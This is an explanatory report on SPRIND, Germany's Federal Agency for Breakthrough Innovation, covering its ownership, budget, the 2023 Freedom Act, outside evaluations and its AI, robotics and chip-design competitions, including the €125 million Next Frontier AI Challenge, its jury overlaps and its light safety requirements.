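# SPRIND, Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation: its leadership and its AI work

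## What SPRIND is, who runs it and how independent it is

SPRIND is a company in Leipzig through which the German federal government finances technologies that might create new industries. The name is short for *Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen*, the Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation ("Disruptive Innovation" in older English texts). The government founded it on 16 December 2019. By the end of April 2026 it had funded 314 projects, according to the Bundesregierung's *Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen* (2026), the federal government's answer to questions from the opposition party AfD. Its largest AI programme, the €125 million Next Frontier AI Challenge, aims to produce three European companies that can compete with the leading US and Chinese labs. SPRIND's independence in pursuing such goals depends on who owns it, who approves its spending and what the law lets it do with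 the money.

### Why Germany wanted such an agency

The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *SPRIND-Freiheitsgesetz* (SPRIND Freedom Act, 2023) defines a breakthrough innovation, or *Sprunginnovation*, as a new solution that fundamentally changes or replaces existing products, technologies or business models. By doing so, it must either open new markets with large potential value or be able to solve a significant technological, social or ecological problem.

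*Evaluation der SPRIND GmbH* (Berghäuser, Stolz et al., 2025), a review for the research ministry, cites messenger-RNA technology as one historical example of a breakthrough innovation. It gave medicine a new way to make vaccines. Making an existing product cheaper or improving its functions does not qualify. A diesel engine that burns five per cent less fuel would fall outside SPRIND's remit, even if it were very profitable.

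German industry has long been good at gradually improving existing technologies, such as the diesel engine. In 2018 the government's Expert Commission on Research and Innovation (EFI) argued that the country's excellent science too seldom led to new kinds of business, and it recommended an agency solely to change that. Private money was also scarce. Investors put about €1.1 billion of venture capital into German companies in 2017, compared with €63.8 billion in the United States. Venture funds also want returns sooner than a technology just out of the laboratory can usually deliver. Founders call the period between research and the first paying customers the "valley of death".

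The people Berghäuser and colleagues interviewed thought a ministry-run funding programme would fail as an alternative to SPRIND, because ministries' funding habits do not suit risky projects. Many of them were SPRIND's own beneficiaries and board members, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But acatech, the national academy of engineering, had reached a similar view before SPRIND existed. It wanted an agency with exceptional independence from political control and a budget rising within five years to as much as €700 million a year.

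### The owner, the supervisory board and the managers

SPRIND is a GmbH, a limited company, and the Federal Republic is its only shareholder. The Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space acts for the shareholder. The ministry shared that role with the economics ministry until May 2025, when the chancellor issued a decree giving it to the research ministry alone. The ministries were still settling the details that November.

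The owner of a German GmbH has almost total power over it. The ministry can give the managers instructions, appoint and dismiss them, overturn decisions of the supervisory board and, as a last resort, dissolve the company. The federal government told parliament in June 2026 that the ministry had never overruled the board. Officials fear that a direct order would drive away private investors and perhaps prompt the managers to resign. SPRIND tends to clear important matters with the ministry beforehand, and its commercial management meets the responsible section there every week.

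The supervisory board has up to ten members. The research, economics and finance ministries send one each, the Bundestag is supposed to have two, and up to five more come from science, business and other parts of society. With five of the ten votes, the ministries and parliamentarians together can block any decision that needs a majority. The board meets three times a year. SPRIND needs its approval for new lines of business and for any commitment that brings the agency's total for one company's project above €10 million.

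The board must also approve competitions that have a budget above €5 million and last more than a year. These include the larger SPRIND Challenges, in which SPRIND pays several teams to work on the same goal and drops some after each stage. Ministries have no direct part in designing a Challenge. SPRIND also does not need the research ministry's separate consent when it runs a Challenge as pre-commercial procurement, which means buying research before there is a product to buy. The ministries therefore influence such a Challenge mainly through their seats on the board.

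Who chairs the board today is less clear than it should be for a public company. In September 2020, SPRIND announced that the board had elected Peter Leibinger, then a senior executive at the machine-tool maker Trumpf, and Birgitta Wolff, an economist and university president, to lead it. Reviewers who attended a meeting in June 2025 found a male chair and a female deputy, which fits Leibinger and Wolff, but did not name them. SPRIND (2026) introduced Leibinger only as president of the Federation of German Industries in its account of an investor event that April.

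The two managing directors are Rafael Laguna de la Vera and Berit Dannenberg, as SPRIND's *Privacy Notice* (2026) confirmed in May. Laguna is a software entrepreneur who earlier led Open-Xchange, a German maker of open-source e-mail software. In July 2019, before SPRIND legally existed, the government chose him to lead it, and he has been its public face ever since. He directs the scientific side (project selection, analysis and the Challenges), while Dannenberg directs the commercial side, including finance and personnel.

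Below them, Carsten Dirks has been chief operating officer since January 2026 and is responsible for AI and robotics. He came from the German AI company Aleph Alpha. Jano Costard heads the Challenges. His team plans topics with the management, drafts the rules and recruits the outside experts for each jury. Johannes Otterbach works on AI and quantum technology.

SPRIND needed the AI appointments. In 2024 interviews about its selection process, outside reviewers heard that it still lacked adequate expertise in AI.

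Ideas submitted outside the competitions are reviewed by analysts, then by innovation managers, and finally by a committee called the "Board of Trüffelschwein" (truffle pig). The managing directors and innovation managers sit on the committee and decide by simple majority, and no ministry official votes at this stage. The first funding is usually a validation contract, a paid study of around eight months that tests whether the idea has breakthrough potential.

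### The budget

The government first planned roughly €1 billion for ten years. The research and economics ministries' allocations soon outgrew that pace:

| Year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget (€ million) | 14.0 | 41.2 | 56.3 | 109.1 | 169.4 | 216.5 |

These sums add up to about €607 million over six years, though SPRIND existed for barely two weeks of the first. For later years the federal government reports a different measure, the amount invested, which rose by more than half, from €259 million in 2024 to €401 million in 2025. Because the measures differ, the jump between the two series is not good evidence of growth. SPRIND now handles several times the €100 million a year in the first plan, but still well under what acatech had in mind.

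Little of this had gone to AI by April 2026. Energy and medicine each accounted for about a quarter of the money SPRIND had committed since its founding, and software for 4.3 per cent. Three competitions on AI topics (machine learning across scattered computers, deepfake detection, and an early round of Next Frontier AI) together made up another 1.5 per cent. A €125 million AI programme is a change of direction for the agency.

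Estimates of SPRIND's running costs differ, but all are modest. In written evidence to a Bundestag committee, *Sachverständigenanhörung im Ausschuss für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung am 8. November 2023*, Laguna de la Vera (2023) put the cost of selecting and looking after projects at about €7 million, against €170 million paid out to them that year. Outside reviewers counted everything from salaries to rent and marketing, and calculated an average of 7.4 per cent of the total budget for 2023 to 2025, based partly on planned figures.

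### What the Freedom Act changed

For its first four years, SPRIND's main way to give a promising project substantial funding was to found a wholly owned subsidiary and apply to the ministries for a repayable loan on the subsidiary's behalf. The inventors kept their own company and signed a cooperation agreement with the subsidiary. By late 2023 SPRIND had 13 such subsidiaries, each with €20 million to €80 million over five years.

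Laguna traced this arrangement to the Federal Audit Office, whose auditors criticized the plans for the agency in October 2018. They recommended repayable funding for research close to the market, and they opposed a special fund outside the ordinary budget because it would make the spending less transparent. The ministries followed that advice. In 2023 Bettina Stark-Watzinger, then research minister, conceded in parliament that the arrangement held the agency back, saying "With lead on your feet you cannot jump."

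Berghäuser and colleagues agreed with Laguna. They found that the subsidiaries became research companies with no commercial business of their own, and that complicated patent negotiations made it hard to bring the technology to market later. Several inventors had turned down SPRIND's money for this reason. The reviewers would keep the model only for special cases, such as complex technical infrastructure.

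Since the Freedom Act took effect at the end of December 2023, SPRIND has been allowed to buy shares in companies, make loans (including convertible loans, which can later turn into shares), commission research and award grants in its own name. It also no longer needs the finance ministry's approval to found a subsidiary.

SPRIND can buy, increase and sell **equity stakes** of up to 25 per cent without federal consent. Above that share, it needs the finance ministry's consent, which the law treats as given if the ministry does not object within four weeks of a complete application. If the ministry does object, it has three months from the complete application to decide, and the law again treats consent as given if it misses that deadline.

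The government's draft had set a longer deadline of three months for stakes worth less than €10 million and no deadline for larger ones. Laguna had asked for one month in every case, so he got most of what he wanted. By June 2026 no SPRIND investment had needed the finance ministry's consent, so the dispute had not yet mattered in practice.

The rules on **unspent money** fall further short of what Laguna and the original plan called for. Federal money normally has to be spent within the budget year, which suits road repairs better than research. In 2018 the cabinet envisaged letting SPRIND carry over its entire budget. Under the Act, the annual budget may allow up to 30 per cent of the funds for breakthrough innovation to be carried over, but it doesn't have to. The Act also contains nothing to stop the government from freezing part of SPRIND's funds. Laguna had complained that it froze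 20 per cent every year, which made planning very difficult.

Half the proceeds from selling shares or patents should go back into breakthrough funding. Laguna had wanted all of the proceeds to go there, partly because he feared that a treasury with a claim on them would press SPRIND to sell too early. He has a point in principle, but there has been almost nothing to divide. SPRIND's total income from outside the federal budget since 2019 was €250,215.70, from a University of Chicago competition.

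Laguna gained most on pay. German bodies that depend on federal money generally may not pay staff more than comparable federal employees earn. SPRIND can now make exceptions for compelling reasons, for its own staff and for staff at its subsidiaries and companies in which it holds shares. Private companies that receive its grants or loans can get the same exemption for their first five years of support. The draft had limited this exemption to two years and excluded some grant recipients, and Laguna had objected to both. SPRIND could hardly have backed AI companies under the old rule, given what AI researchers can earn elsewhere.

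Laguna lost the argument over **ministry supervision**. The research ministry may check that SPRIND acts lawfully, which nobody disputed. It also kept a limited *Fachaufsicht*, a power to supervise how well SPRIND does its work, focused on proper procedures and economical management. Laguna said this duplicated the supervisory board's job. An interest group, by contrast, used its comment on the bill, in the Bundestag's Lobbyregister, to call for regular checks on spending and more open selection criteria because of SPRIND's "immense" budget. EFI had welcomed the bill as a chance to move research policy away from risk aversion and close control. Parliament kept the limited supervision and ordered a review of it.

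The new instruments accounted for less than a tenth of SPRIND's investment in 2025. The agency reported €13 million in equity, €20.2 million in convertible loans and €4.3 million in grants for the year.

### What outside reviewers have found

The first full review, by Berghäuser and colleagues, was favourable. They judged that SPRIND filled a gap no other German funder covered, and that its staff worked quickly. The average time from a submitted idea to a validation contract had fallen by about a third, to under six months. They praised the Challenges but warned that a technology can win every stage and still find no buyer, so SPRIND has to help teams find other investors. The research ministry had commissioned the review, which came too early to tell whether any project would turn out to be a breakthrough.

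Its most pointed advice concerned the programmes that ministries had begun to commission from SPRIND. The agency is free to refuse them, but the reviewers feared that it would take on work any other agency could do. The practice has continued, and in October 2026 SPRIND started a nuclear fusion programme on behalf of the research ministry, according to its announcement *NÄCHSTER SCHRITT ZUM FUSIONSKRAFTWERK*. Fusion would certainly qualify as a breakthrough, but refusing a ministry that also acts as SPRIND's owner is delicate.

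SPRIND has few concrete results. Of its 314 projects up to April 2026, 172 did not realise the breakthrough potential it had seen in them, and it gave them no further money. Because SPRIND has a mandate to take risks, a much lower number would be more worrying.

In a December 2025 survey, 162 of 235 project teams replied, and half of those reported revenue, which totalled about €71 million for the year. The teams also reported around €2.80 of private capital for every euro of public money. That ratio covers only the teams that chose to answer, and they might have raised some of the private money without SPRIND.

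The German government does not calculate a return on investment for SPRIND because, it says, such methods miss benefits that take many years to appear. This is reasonable for a seven-year-old agency, but it leaves parliament with little to judge by. Many older contracts did not require companies to report their revenue after their funding ended. SPRIND has included broader reporting requirements in its contracts since the start of 2026, and planned a much larger survey for December 2026.

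SPRIND also shows signs of strain. Submissions rose from 447 in 2024 to 686 in 2025, while the share of planned cases that staff processed fell from 78 to 63.8 per cent, against a target of 80.

The review of ministry supervision that parliament had ordered was published in November 2025. Jan Biela and colleagues, from the consultancy Technopolis and the research institute Fraunhofer ISI, compared SPRIND with the British agency ARIA, Sweden's Vinnova and Switzerland's Innosuisse. They found the state's control over SPRIND comparatively strong, because federal representatives hold half the board seats and alone act as the shareholder. They could identify nothing the *Fachaufsicht* achieved that the board and the owner could not achieve without it, and recommended abolishing it. The ministry's own officials said they could do without it.

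The argument for keeping the *Fachaufsicht* is that a minister who answers to parliament for public money should be able to control how an agency spends it. One board member defended the power. Even without it, though, the minister would keep the shareholder's rights, which reach much further. The *Fachaufsicht* differs mainly in being easy to use. A single section of the ministry can invoke it without persuading other ministries or the board, and could in theory demand to see every decision in advance. Such delays would do real damage to an agency that competes with private investors for start-ups.

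The recommendation is based on only 14 interviews with 19 people, five of them from SPRIND, and a change of government kept the reviewers from speaking to the ministry's board member. But the argument needs little evidence, since it follows largely from the company's statutes. In June 2026 the government replied that the ministry and SPRIND were drafting a paper on "principles of cooperation", but it did not commit to changing the law.

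## How the Next Frontier AI Challenge works

The rules of Next Frontier AI, SPRIND's largest Challenge yet, are mostly the agency's own.

### The Challenge as a way to fund research

In a Challenge, SPRIND sets a goal that most experts would consider valuable but probably out of reach, and teams compete to reach it by different methods. Jano Costard, who built the programme, explained the reasons for this design in FreakTakes' *An Interview with Jano Costard, Head of Challenges at SPRIN-D*.

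A German research grant usually commits the applicant to a detailed plan for three to five years. Applicants even have to estimate the cost of train tickets years ahead, Costard complained, and later prove that they spent the money as planned. SPRIND looks at new data and working demonstrators instead of receipts, and it accepts that most experiments will only show what doesn't work. One team in a Challenge on antiviral drugs completely changed its drug's delivery mechanism in the middle of a stage, and it only had to call SPRIND and explain the data.

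A Challenge pays for research as it happens and, as Science|Business pointed out, has no prize at the end. A prize pays only those who have already succeeded, so contestants need other money for their research, which Costard thinks is usually missing in SPRIND's fields. The drawback of a Challenge is that SPRIND continues with the teams it chose at the start, while someone with a better idea can often enter a prize contest late.

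Unlike a venture investor, SPRIND takes no shares in return for Challenge money, so the Challenge itself would bring the German state no profit even if a team became worth billions. SPRIND can invest separately later, and Costard says it can provide up to 70 per cent of a financing round.

Legally, the teams are contractors who sell research to SPRIND. EU state-aid rules require that SPRIND get something in return for its money, so it can demand a non-exclusive right to use the results. Since March 2026, its contracts have limited this right to SPRIND's own purposes.

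SPRIND advertises that teams "keep full ownership of what they build", but a team that fails to use or market its results commercially within an agreed period may have to hand them over for free, according to SPRIND's *FAQ* (2026) on intellectual property. SPRIND can also make such a team license the results to others on fair terms. It has never commercialised a team's results itself, apart from open-source work. These clauses pose little risk to a winner with customers, but they matter more to a team that SPRIND drops after seven months with promising but unfinished research.

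Costard is proudest of SPRIND's speed. He aims to sign contracts 14 days after the application deadline, compared with a typical six months for German grants, according to Times Higher Education's *Two-week research grant approval ‘key to supporting innovation’*. Next Frontier AI was slower, with more than three weeks between the deadline and the final pitches. Speed matters because AI researchers have other offers, and it is one of the few advantages a public funder can give them. A venture-funded team in an earlier AI Challenge told Costard that it had dropped its policy against applying for public money because SPRIND worked differently.

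### From the announcement to the ten teams

SPRIND announced the Challenge on 3 December 2025 at EurIPS, an AI conference in Copenhagen. SPRIND's *LEAPFROGGING OUR WAY TO EUROPEAN SOVEREIGNTY IN AI* (2025) presented the competition as the start of a five-to-seven-year initiative. Johannes Otterbach and Mirko Holzer, who then led the Challenge, introduced it at the conference. By May 2026 Otterbach was leading it with Carsten Dirks. Holzer seems to have moved to Silvion Capital, an investment firm that backs new AI companies.

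SPRIND held a Funke ("spark"), its smaller and shorter type of competition, to keep promising teams from breaking up before the main competition, which was due to start in July 2026. Applications closed on 11 January and the pitches took place online on 22 January. According to SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI Concepts*, up to six teams could receive €200,000 each, and up to five of them another €300,000.

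Only two reached the second stage, one working on a world model for molecular biology and the other on an efficient way to build world models while a system is running. A world model is an AI system's internal simulation of its surroundings, which it uses to predict what will happen next. SPRIND lists them by project, not company, so it is hard to tell whether either went on to the Challenge. In *SPRIND*, Mörsch also gave a February deadline for a second Funke, but SPRIND appears to have published an outcome for only one Funke.

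The call for the main Challenge was open from 30 April to 1 June 2026, about half the usual eight weeks, according to Tech.eu's *SPRIND launches €125M Next Frontier AI challenge to back new AI paradigms* (2026). Teams that had seen the December announcement had plenty of notice. A team needed a European legal entity by the time it received funding, and its actual headquarters had to be in the EU, the European Free Trade Association, the United Kingdom or Israel.

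Applications came from more than 30 countries. After pitches on 24 and 25 June, SPRIND (2026) announced the ten teams on 17 July. German taxpayers are paying mostly for companies in other countries, since three teams are German, two each come from Britain, France and Switzerland, and one is Italian.

Eight of the ten teams let SPRIND publish their names: After Labs, Aionic Labs, Continuous Intelligence, Feyer, Ontic Labs, Paradigma, UMA and Weight Space Labs. In late November, SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI* page still listed the other two as in "stealth mode". By then all ten had been working for about four months, and SPRIND had reported no technical results or departures. The first substantial news should come in February 2027, when the jury decides which teams continue.

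### The money and the timetable

| Stage | Period | Teams | Maximum per team | Maximum in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 2026 to February 2027 | 10 | €3 million | €30 million |
| 2 | to October 2027 | 6 | €8 million | €48 million |
| 3 | to July 2028 | 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million |

The total is €124.5 million before VAT, which SPRIND rounds up to €125 million. The three finalists get up to €26.5 million each, almost two-thirds of the money. A team that leaves after the second stage gets €11 million, and the four that leave first get €3 million each.

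These sums are unusually large for SPRIND. SPRIND (2026) tells investors that its Challenge teams currently receive between €500,000 and €3 million per stage, so the last stage of this Challenge pays about five times the usual maximum. Teams may spend the money on American cloud computing if that suits their work best.

The milestones become more commercial as the sums grow. In the first stage, a team has to produce early evidence for its central idea, such as a technical report or an experimental model. SPRIND's *NEXT FRONTIER AI CHALLENGE* (2026), a presentation for applicants, lists two main goals for the second stage, which are to establish whether the team's method improves predictably as it grows and to find "technical secrets" that make it five to ten times better on relevant measures. By the end of the third stage, SPRIND expects a working prototype, applications that users are testing,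 long-term access to computing power and accounts ready for large investors to inspect.

Few of these milestones are numerical. Costard told Science|Business that SPRIND relies less on fixed targets than the US energy research agency ARPA-E does, so that it can keep a really interesting technology even if it misses a target. That makes sense when the ten teams are building such different things, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a team deserved to advance.

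SPRIND can also end a whole Challenge early. It stopped one on artificial human tissue after the first stage because no team had made enough progress.

### The billion euros that SPRIND does not have

Each winner should then raise another €1 billion. This money is not part of the Challenge budget, and SPRIND has not always made that clear. In December 2025 it promoted its podcast episode *#117 Mirko Holzer und Johannes Otterbach* (2025) by asking why it had "committed to raise and spend 3 billion Euros" on three labs. A more careful disclaimer under a later interview with Otterbach, SPRIND's *This initiative exists to bring Europe back to the table*, states that SPRIND helps the teams look for the money but accepts no liability if outside investors do not provide it.

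The disclaimer is more credible, because SPRIND invested €401 million in all its work in 2025. Contributing the 70 per cent that Costard mentioned to a single billion-euro round would require €700 million for one company. In the interview, Otterbach still set a goal for all three winners to have commitments from investors by autumn 2028.

SPRIND is trying to improve the winners' chances of raising money by recruiting investors now as "advocates" for the programme. In *The people and institutions building this with us*, SPRIND offers them a chance to invest after the state has paid for the riskiest phase. To qualify, a venture firm must manage at least €100 million and be able to take part in rounds of €50 million or more. Each winner is looking for €1 billion. HV Capital, one of the larger firms on SPRIND's list, manages €2.8 billion in total, and many of the others invest mainly in very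 young companies.

Some European AI start-ups raised about a billion dollars in a single round in 2026, so the target is conceivable. But most of the money would have to come from much larger investors than those SPRIND has gathered so far.

### The tenfold test

To enter, a team had to propose an approach that promised at least a tenfold improvement on one or more essential measures. SPRIND's examples were data efficiency, energy consumption and the ability to learn continuously.

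Suppose an existing model needs a million labelled photographs to spot faulty parts on a production line with 95 per cent accuracy. A new model that reaches the same accuracy with 100,000 photographs is ten times as data-efficient and would pass. One that needs 300,000 would fail, even though a factory might still find it very useful.

This comparison doesn't mean much unless accuracy stays the same, because a team can easily use less data if it accepts more mistakes. Continual learning is harder to measure because it has no obvious unit. At the start, teams only had to promise the improvement, so the second-stage milestone of five to ten times is the more serious test. A team could still meet the lower end of that range with half of what it had promised.

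SPRIND also ruled out several kinds of project:

- copies or variants of existing models
- minor improvements to the transformer, the design behind today's large language models
- small efficiency gains, for example from storing a model's numbers less precisely
- ordinary AI agents, and existing models adapted to a single field
- projects whose main idea is to use more computing power

The remaining range of approaches is broad. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* listed some of SPRIND's suggested directions, including language models that refine a whole text in several passes, systems that combine neural networks with logical rules, and models for designing proteins or materials.

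### What the teams are building

SPRIND described the teams' approaches in July without saying which team was pursuing which. Several teams are working on AI for the physical world. A robot with a good **world model** can predict what will happen if it pushes a cup towards the edge of a table, without having to try it. Another project in this group develops algorithms that invent industrial hardware.

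Aionic Labs works on **live sensor data**. Factories, hospitals and power grids produce continuous measurements, which the company argues today's AI handles badly. Language models can read a doctor's notes but cannot reason properly about a heart trace, while specialised models can read the trace but not the notes. Aionic Labs' OpenTSLM is meant to do both, so a doctor could ask in ordinary language why a patient's heartbeat had changed. This is probably the easiest of the ideas to sell to European industry.

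**Continual learning** means that a model keeps learning after its initial training. Most current models can look things up or keep notes, but their networks don't change until the developer trains them again. SPRIND is funding work on systems that would update their world model with every interaction. Continuous Intelligence may be the team doing this work, though its name is only weak evidence for that.

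Some teams want to **automate scientific discovery**, though SPRIND has given little detail about how. They will face intense competition from the leading labs, whose general-purpose models already do a good deal of original research.

The most unusual approach is to train a model on **the weights of other neural networks** instead of on text or images. Weights are the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. *WeightCLIP* (Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues, 2026) uses a "model zoo", a collection of networks trained on different data and with different settings. The weights of these networks already hold a condensed form of what they learned, so a model trained on them might produce a new network with far less computation than ordinary training.

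The researchers are at the University of St. Gallen. One of the ten teams is a spin-out from there, very likely Weight Space Labs, since the researchers call their field "weight space learning". In one experiment on satellite and aerial images, the method took 350 hours of processor time to match what normally takes 12,000, according to a summary of The TWIML AI Podcast's *Why Models Are AI’s Next Training Dataset with Damian Borth* (2026). That is about 34 times faster and would easily pass SPRIND's test. The advantage shrinks if one counts the time it took to train the networks in the zoo. A result in one specialised field also doesn't show that the method works for large language models, which is what SPRIND hopes for.

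Less is public about the other teams. Cyber Valley, an AI research network in south-west Germany, says Ontic Labs and Feyer are spin-outs from its partner institutions around Tübingen. The ten teams' founders include people who used to work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Hugging Face.

### The jury

Ten people judge the teams. Neil Lawrence of Cambridge and Søren Hauberg of the Technical University of Denmark are professors of machine learning or related fields. Philipp Herzig is chief technology officer of the software company SAP, Yu-Ting Kuo is a former Microsoft executive, and Andreas Köpf used to lead AI at Aleph Alpha. Markus Wulfmeier is chief scientist at the robotics company Nomagic, and Pim de Witte and Daniel Dippold are founders. Allison Duettmann runs the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit in San Francisco, and Otterbach works for SPRIND. Costard normally prefers six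 to eight jurors because large committees tend to agree on the safest choice.

In practice, the jury seems to decide which teams advance. SPRIND says so in the call for applications, although it writes on the Challenge page that the jury "assists" it in selecting teams. Costard told FreakTakes that the jurors have the final say and that his job is to guide them to a consensus. He said he had done this in about 30 sessions without a deadlock. After the jury decides, SPRIND's managing directors sign the contracts.

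Many Challenges also give jurors a "golden ticket" in the first selection, which lets one juror admit a team without convincing the others. Costard uses it to protect unusual ideas. SPRIND has not said whether any juror used one in the Next Frontier AI Challenge.

SPRIND calls the jury independent, and nine of its ten members come from outside the agency. The tenth, Otterbach, co-initiated the Challenge, helps to lead it and supports the teams he judges. He has no obvious reason to prefer one team to another, but he does have a strong reason to want the programme to look successful. This could matter in February if only three or four teams deserve to continue and there is room for six. SPRIND could easily let him advise the jury without being a member.

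There are smaller overlaps too. SAP is one of the programme's corporate advocates, which SPRIND offers early access to the labs and a chance to buy shares. Herzig is therefore helping to choose companies in which his employer, SAP, may later invest. Trumpf is another corporate advocate, and the list of individual advocates says the chairman of its supervisory board also chairs SPRIND's. This is evidently Peter Leibinger, whom SPRIND's board elected chairman in 2020 and who still seems to hold the post. Such connections are hard to avoid if SPRIND wants German industry to buy from the winners, but it should publish how it handles them.

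### Safety

Under the published selection criteria, the jury assesses the approach, the work plan, the team and the economic prospects. Neither these criteria nor the milestones for the three stages include the safety of the models, even though the last stage involves tests with users.

Some of the people involved have given safety a good deal of thought. In SPRIND's *There's a window of two or three years*, Duettmann compared the duties of AI developers to those of drug companies and airlines. She wants evaluations that the lab did not design itself, attempts by outsiders to make the model misbehave, and research into models' inner workings that expands as their abilities grow. Otterbach said that more powerful AI brings more responsibility. But these are personal views, and teams don't have to act on them to stay in the competition. SPRIND does promise its corporate advocates influence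 over the labs' "safety requirements", which would leave many decisions about safety to future customers.

A €3 million prototype is unlikely to do much harm, and extra paperwork would take up small teams' time, so it is reasonable for SPRIND to ask for little in the first stage. These reasons are weaker in later stages, because SPRIND wants the winners to compete with the world's most advanced labs. Continual learning adds another problem, because a model that changes with every conversation may no longer behave as it did when it was tested. SPRIND could address much of this by requiring an outside evaluation before the third-stage teams let users try their systems.

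## SPRIND's other AI programmes

Between August and October 2026, SPRIND announced three more competitions that depend on AI. Two of them, on robots and chip design, have a combined budget of up to €130 million, slightly more than Next Frontier AI's, though a Dutch agency is a partner in the chip competition.

### Robots for unfamiliar places

The Next Frontier Robotics Challenge is meant to produce robots that can cope with changes in their surroundings or tasks. Industrial robots are good at repeating one movement in a place built for them, but a welding robot can't adjust if someone moves the table or gives it a different part. SPRIND's *Introducing the Next Frontier Robotics Challenge* (2026) names logistics, care and construction as the main uses.

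Teams compete in two tracks. In "Integrated Platforms" they build complete robots that can do several kinds of work. In "Hardware Components" they develop grippers, sensors or joints that perform far better than existing ones. Both tracks last 36 months and have four stages. Teams first test their ideas in the laboratory and then in real workplaces. In the third stage they combine their parts into one system, and in the fourth they make different systems work together.

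SPRIND expects the teams to cooperate more as the competition goes on and to help develop common standards. A warehouse could then buy a robotic hand, an arm and the controlling AI model from three different companies. American and Chinese companies are investing billions in closed systems, in which one company controls everything. The modular approach suits Europe, which has many specialised suppliers and few very large companies. Its drawback is that the suppliers have to agree on each change, whereas a company with a closed system can redesign the hand and the software together.

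SPRIND has set aside up to €90 million for up to 15 teams. According to SPRIND's *Next Frontier Robotics*, each team can receive up to €7.2 million under a fixed-price contract based on the team's own cost estimate. Fifteen teams at the maximum would cost €108 million, so the budget is enough for 15 only if some drop out or ask for less.

Applications closed on 22 October, and by early December SPRIND had chosen 15 teams. Twelve are in Germany, according to Cyber Valley's *TakTile Robotics selected for SPRIND’s Robotics Challenge* (2026), but only three of the ten Next Frontier AI teams are German. Germany's strength in mechanical engineering probably explains much of the difference.

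One of the 15 is Capandji, a start-up from the Berliner Hochschule für Technik (BHT), a university of applied sciences. The start-up is developing a soft robotic hand with four fingers, a thumb and a movable wrist, according to idw's *SPRIND-Finanzierung für Roboter-Start-up der BHT* (2026).

A rigid gripper needs software that can determine an object's position and shape almost exactly. A soft hand gives way on contact and moulds itself to the object, so small errors matter less. Capandji's hand can also vary its stiffness, so it could stay loose around a tomato and stiffen to hold a screwdriver. This moves part of the intelligence needed for gripping from the software into the hardware and helps the hand survive knocks.

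Steffen Puhlmann did most of the development at BHT, where he had worked since 2021, and Adrian Sieler joined him there in 2026. Both left the university on 30 November to work on the company. BHT remains involved as a subcontractor, and its researchers are adapting the original hand for a robot that will tend tomato plants and help prepare medicines for home care. Public research money had already paid for much of the hand's development, and SPRIND is now funding its move from university project to product. Capandji will receive the full €7.2 million only if it succeeds in the later stages.

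### The companies that are supposed to become customers

On 23 September SPRIND launched a Corporate Advocates Program to bring in large companies for both Next Frontier Challenges. Robotics teams need somewhere to test their machines and, later, buyers. A logistics company could let a team try its gripper on real parcels, for instance, and a hospital supplier could provide data for an AI model.

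To join, a company must have its headquarters or most of its operations in Europe. It also needs a specific use for advanced AI, and either annual revenue above €500 million or a strategic role in a field where AI matters. SPRIND lists 27 corporate advocates, 20 of them German, and will accept no more than 30. They include a chipmaker, a drug company, two insurers and three companies that SPRIND classes as defence technology.

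The list of advocates is impressive, but their obligations are light. A company only has to be willing to sign a pilot agreement lasting several years, contribute data or a test environment, or consider investing in a later financing round. A company that only agrees to consider investing therefore counts as much as one that provides a test environment. The number of signed pilot agreements would be a much better measure of the programme than the number of advocates.

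Members of SPRIND's robotics jury also have overlapping roles. Stefan Hartung became chief executive of Bosch in 2022, and SPRIND's description of one corporate advocate clearly fits Bosch. Another juror, Christopher Kränzler, is SPRIND's robotics expert. Both know the field well, but their positions raise the same concerns as those of Herzig and Otterbach on the AI jury.

### Chip design in weeks

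On the day SPRIND launched the advocates programme, it announced a €40 million competition to design AI chips using AI. This is the first programme it has funded jointly with the Netherlands' National Agency for Disruptive Innovation (NADI). According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Germany and the Netherlands put €40M into using AI to design AI chips*, NADI was then a month old and had just received €500 million, and SPRIND had advised the Dutch government on how to set it up.

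Designing an advanced chip currently takes two to four years, and the agencies want AI to reduce this to weeks. Costard called this "several orders of magnitude acceleration", which is an exaggeration. Going from three years to three weeks would make the work about 50 times faster, which is less than two orders of magnitude.

Hart (2026) reported in *SPRIND, NADI Launch €40M AI-Native Chip Design Challenge* that the competition concentrates on two parts of the design process. The first is **architecture exploration**. Before engineers draw any circuits, they decide how many processing units the chip will have, how much memory sits beside them and how data moves between the two. Ten such decisions with five options each allow almost 10 million different chips. A detailed simulation of one can take hours, so engineers try a few designs that resemble chips they know. An AI model could learn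 from several hundred simulations to predict the speed and energy use of the rest, and engineers would then simulate only the most promising.

The second is **verification**, in which engineers check that a design does what it should before a factory makes it. They can't test every case, because even a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, far more than any computer could try. Engineers therefore choose their tests carefully and prove some properties mathematically. AI can write tests for neglected parts of the design, trace the cause of a failure and help with the proofs. Nobody can repair a faulty circuit once it is in silicon, so if engineers miss a fault, the company may have to correct the design and pay for another production run.

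Between these steps, engineers also write the circuit in a specialised programming language and arrange its components on the chip. Teams would have to speed up this work too to cut design time from years to weeks. Manufacturing then takes months more, which better design tools won't shorten.

Over a total of 20 months, seven teams will receive €2.6 million each, and three finalists will receive another €7 million each. A finalist can therefore receive €9.6 million, more than a robotics team can earn in three years.

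The competition covers chips for training AI models and chips for inference, which means running trained models. Jelle Prins, a co-founder of NADI, compared using Nvidia's powerful chips for inference to "doing your shopping with a truck". Faster design would help most with specialised chips, such as those made for inference. A company that spends years designing a chip needs to sell a great many to recover the cost, but if design took weeks, a chip for a single type of medical scanner might be worth making.

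Stanciuc is right that €40 million won't create a competitor to Nvidia, but it could pay for useful design tools. The teams will face strong rivals in that market too, since Synopsys and Cadence, the leading makers of chip-design software, already sell AI tools for parts of the process. ASML, the Netherlands' best-known chip company, is a limited advantage because it builds machines for printing chips, and this competition is about designing them.

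### Microorganisms and medical data

SPRIND and the environment ministry (BMUKN) are running their first joint Challenge, a competition for teams that use AI and microorganisms to break down waste and turn it into chemicals and materials. BMUKN announced it on 1 October 2026 in *Bundesumweltministerium startet erste gemeinsame SPRIND-Challenge für Biotech-Durchbruch in der Kreislaufwirtschaft*.

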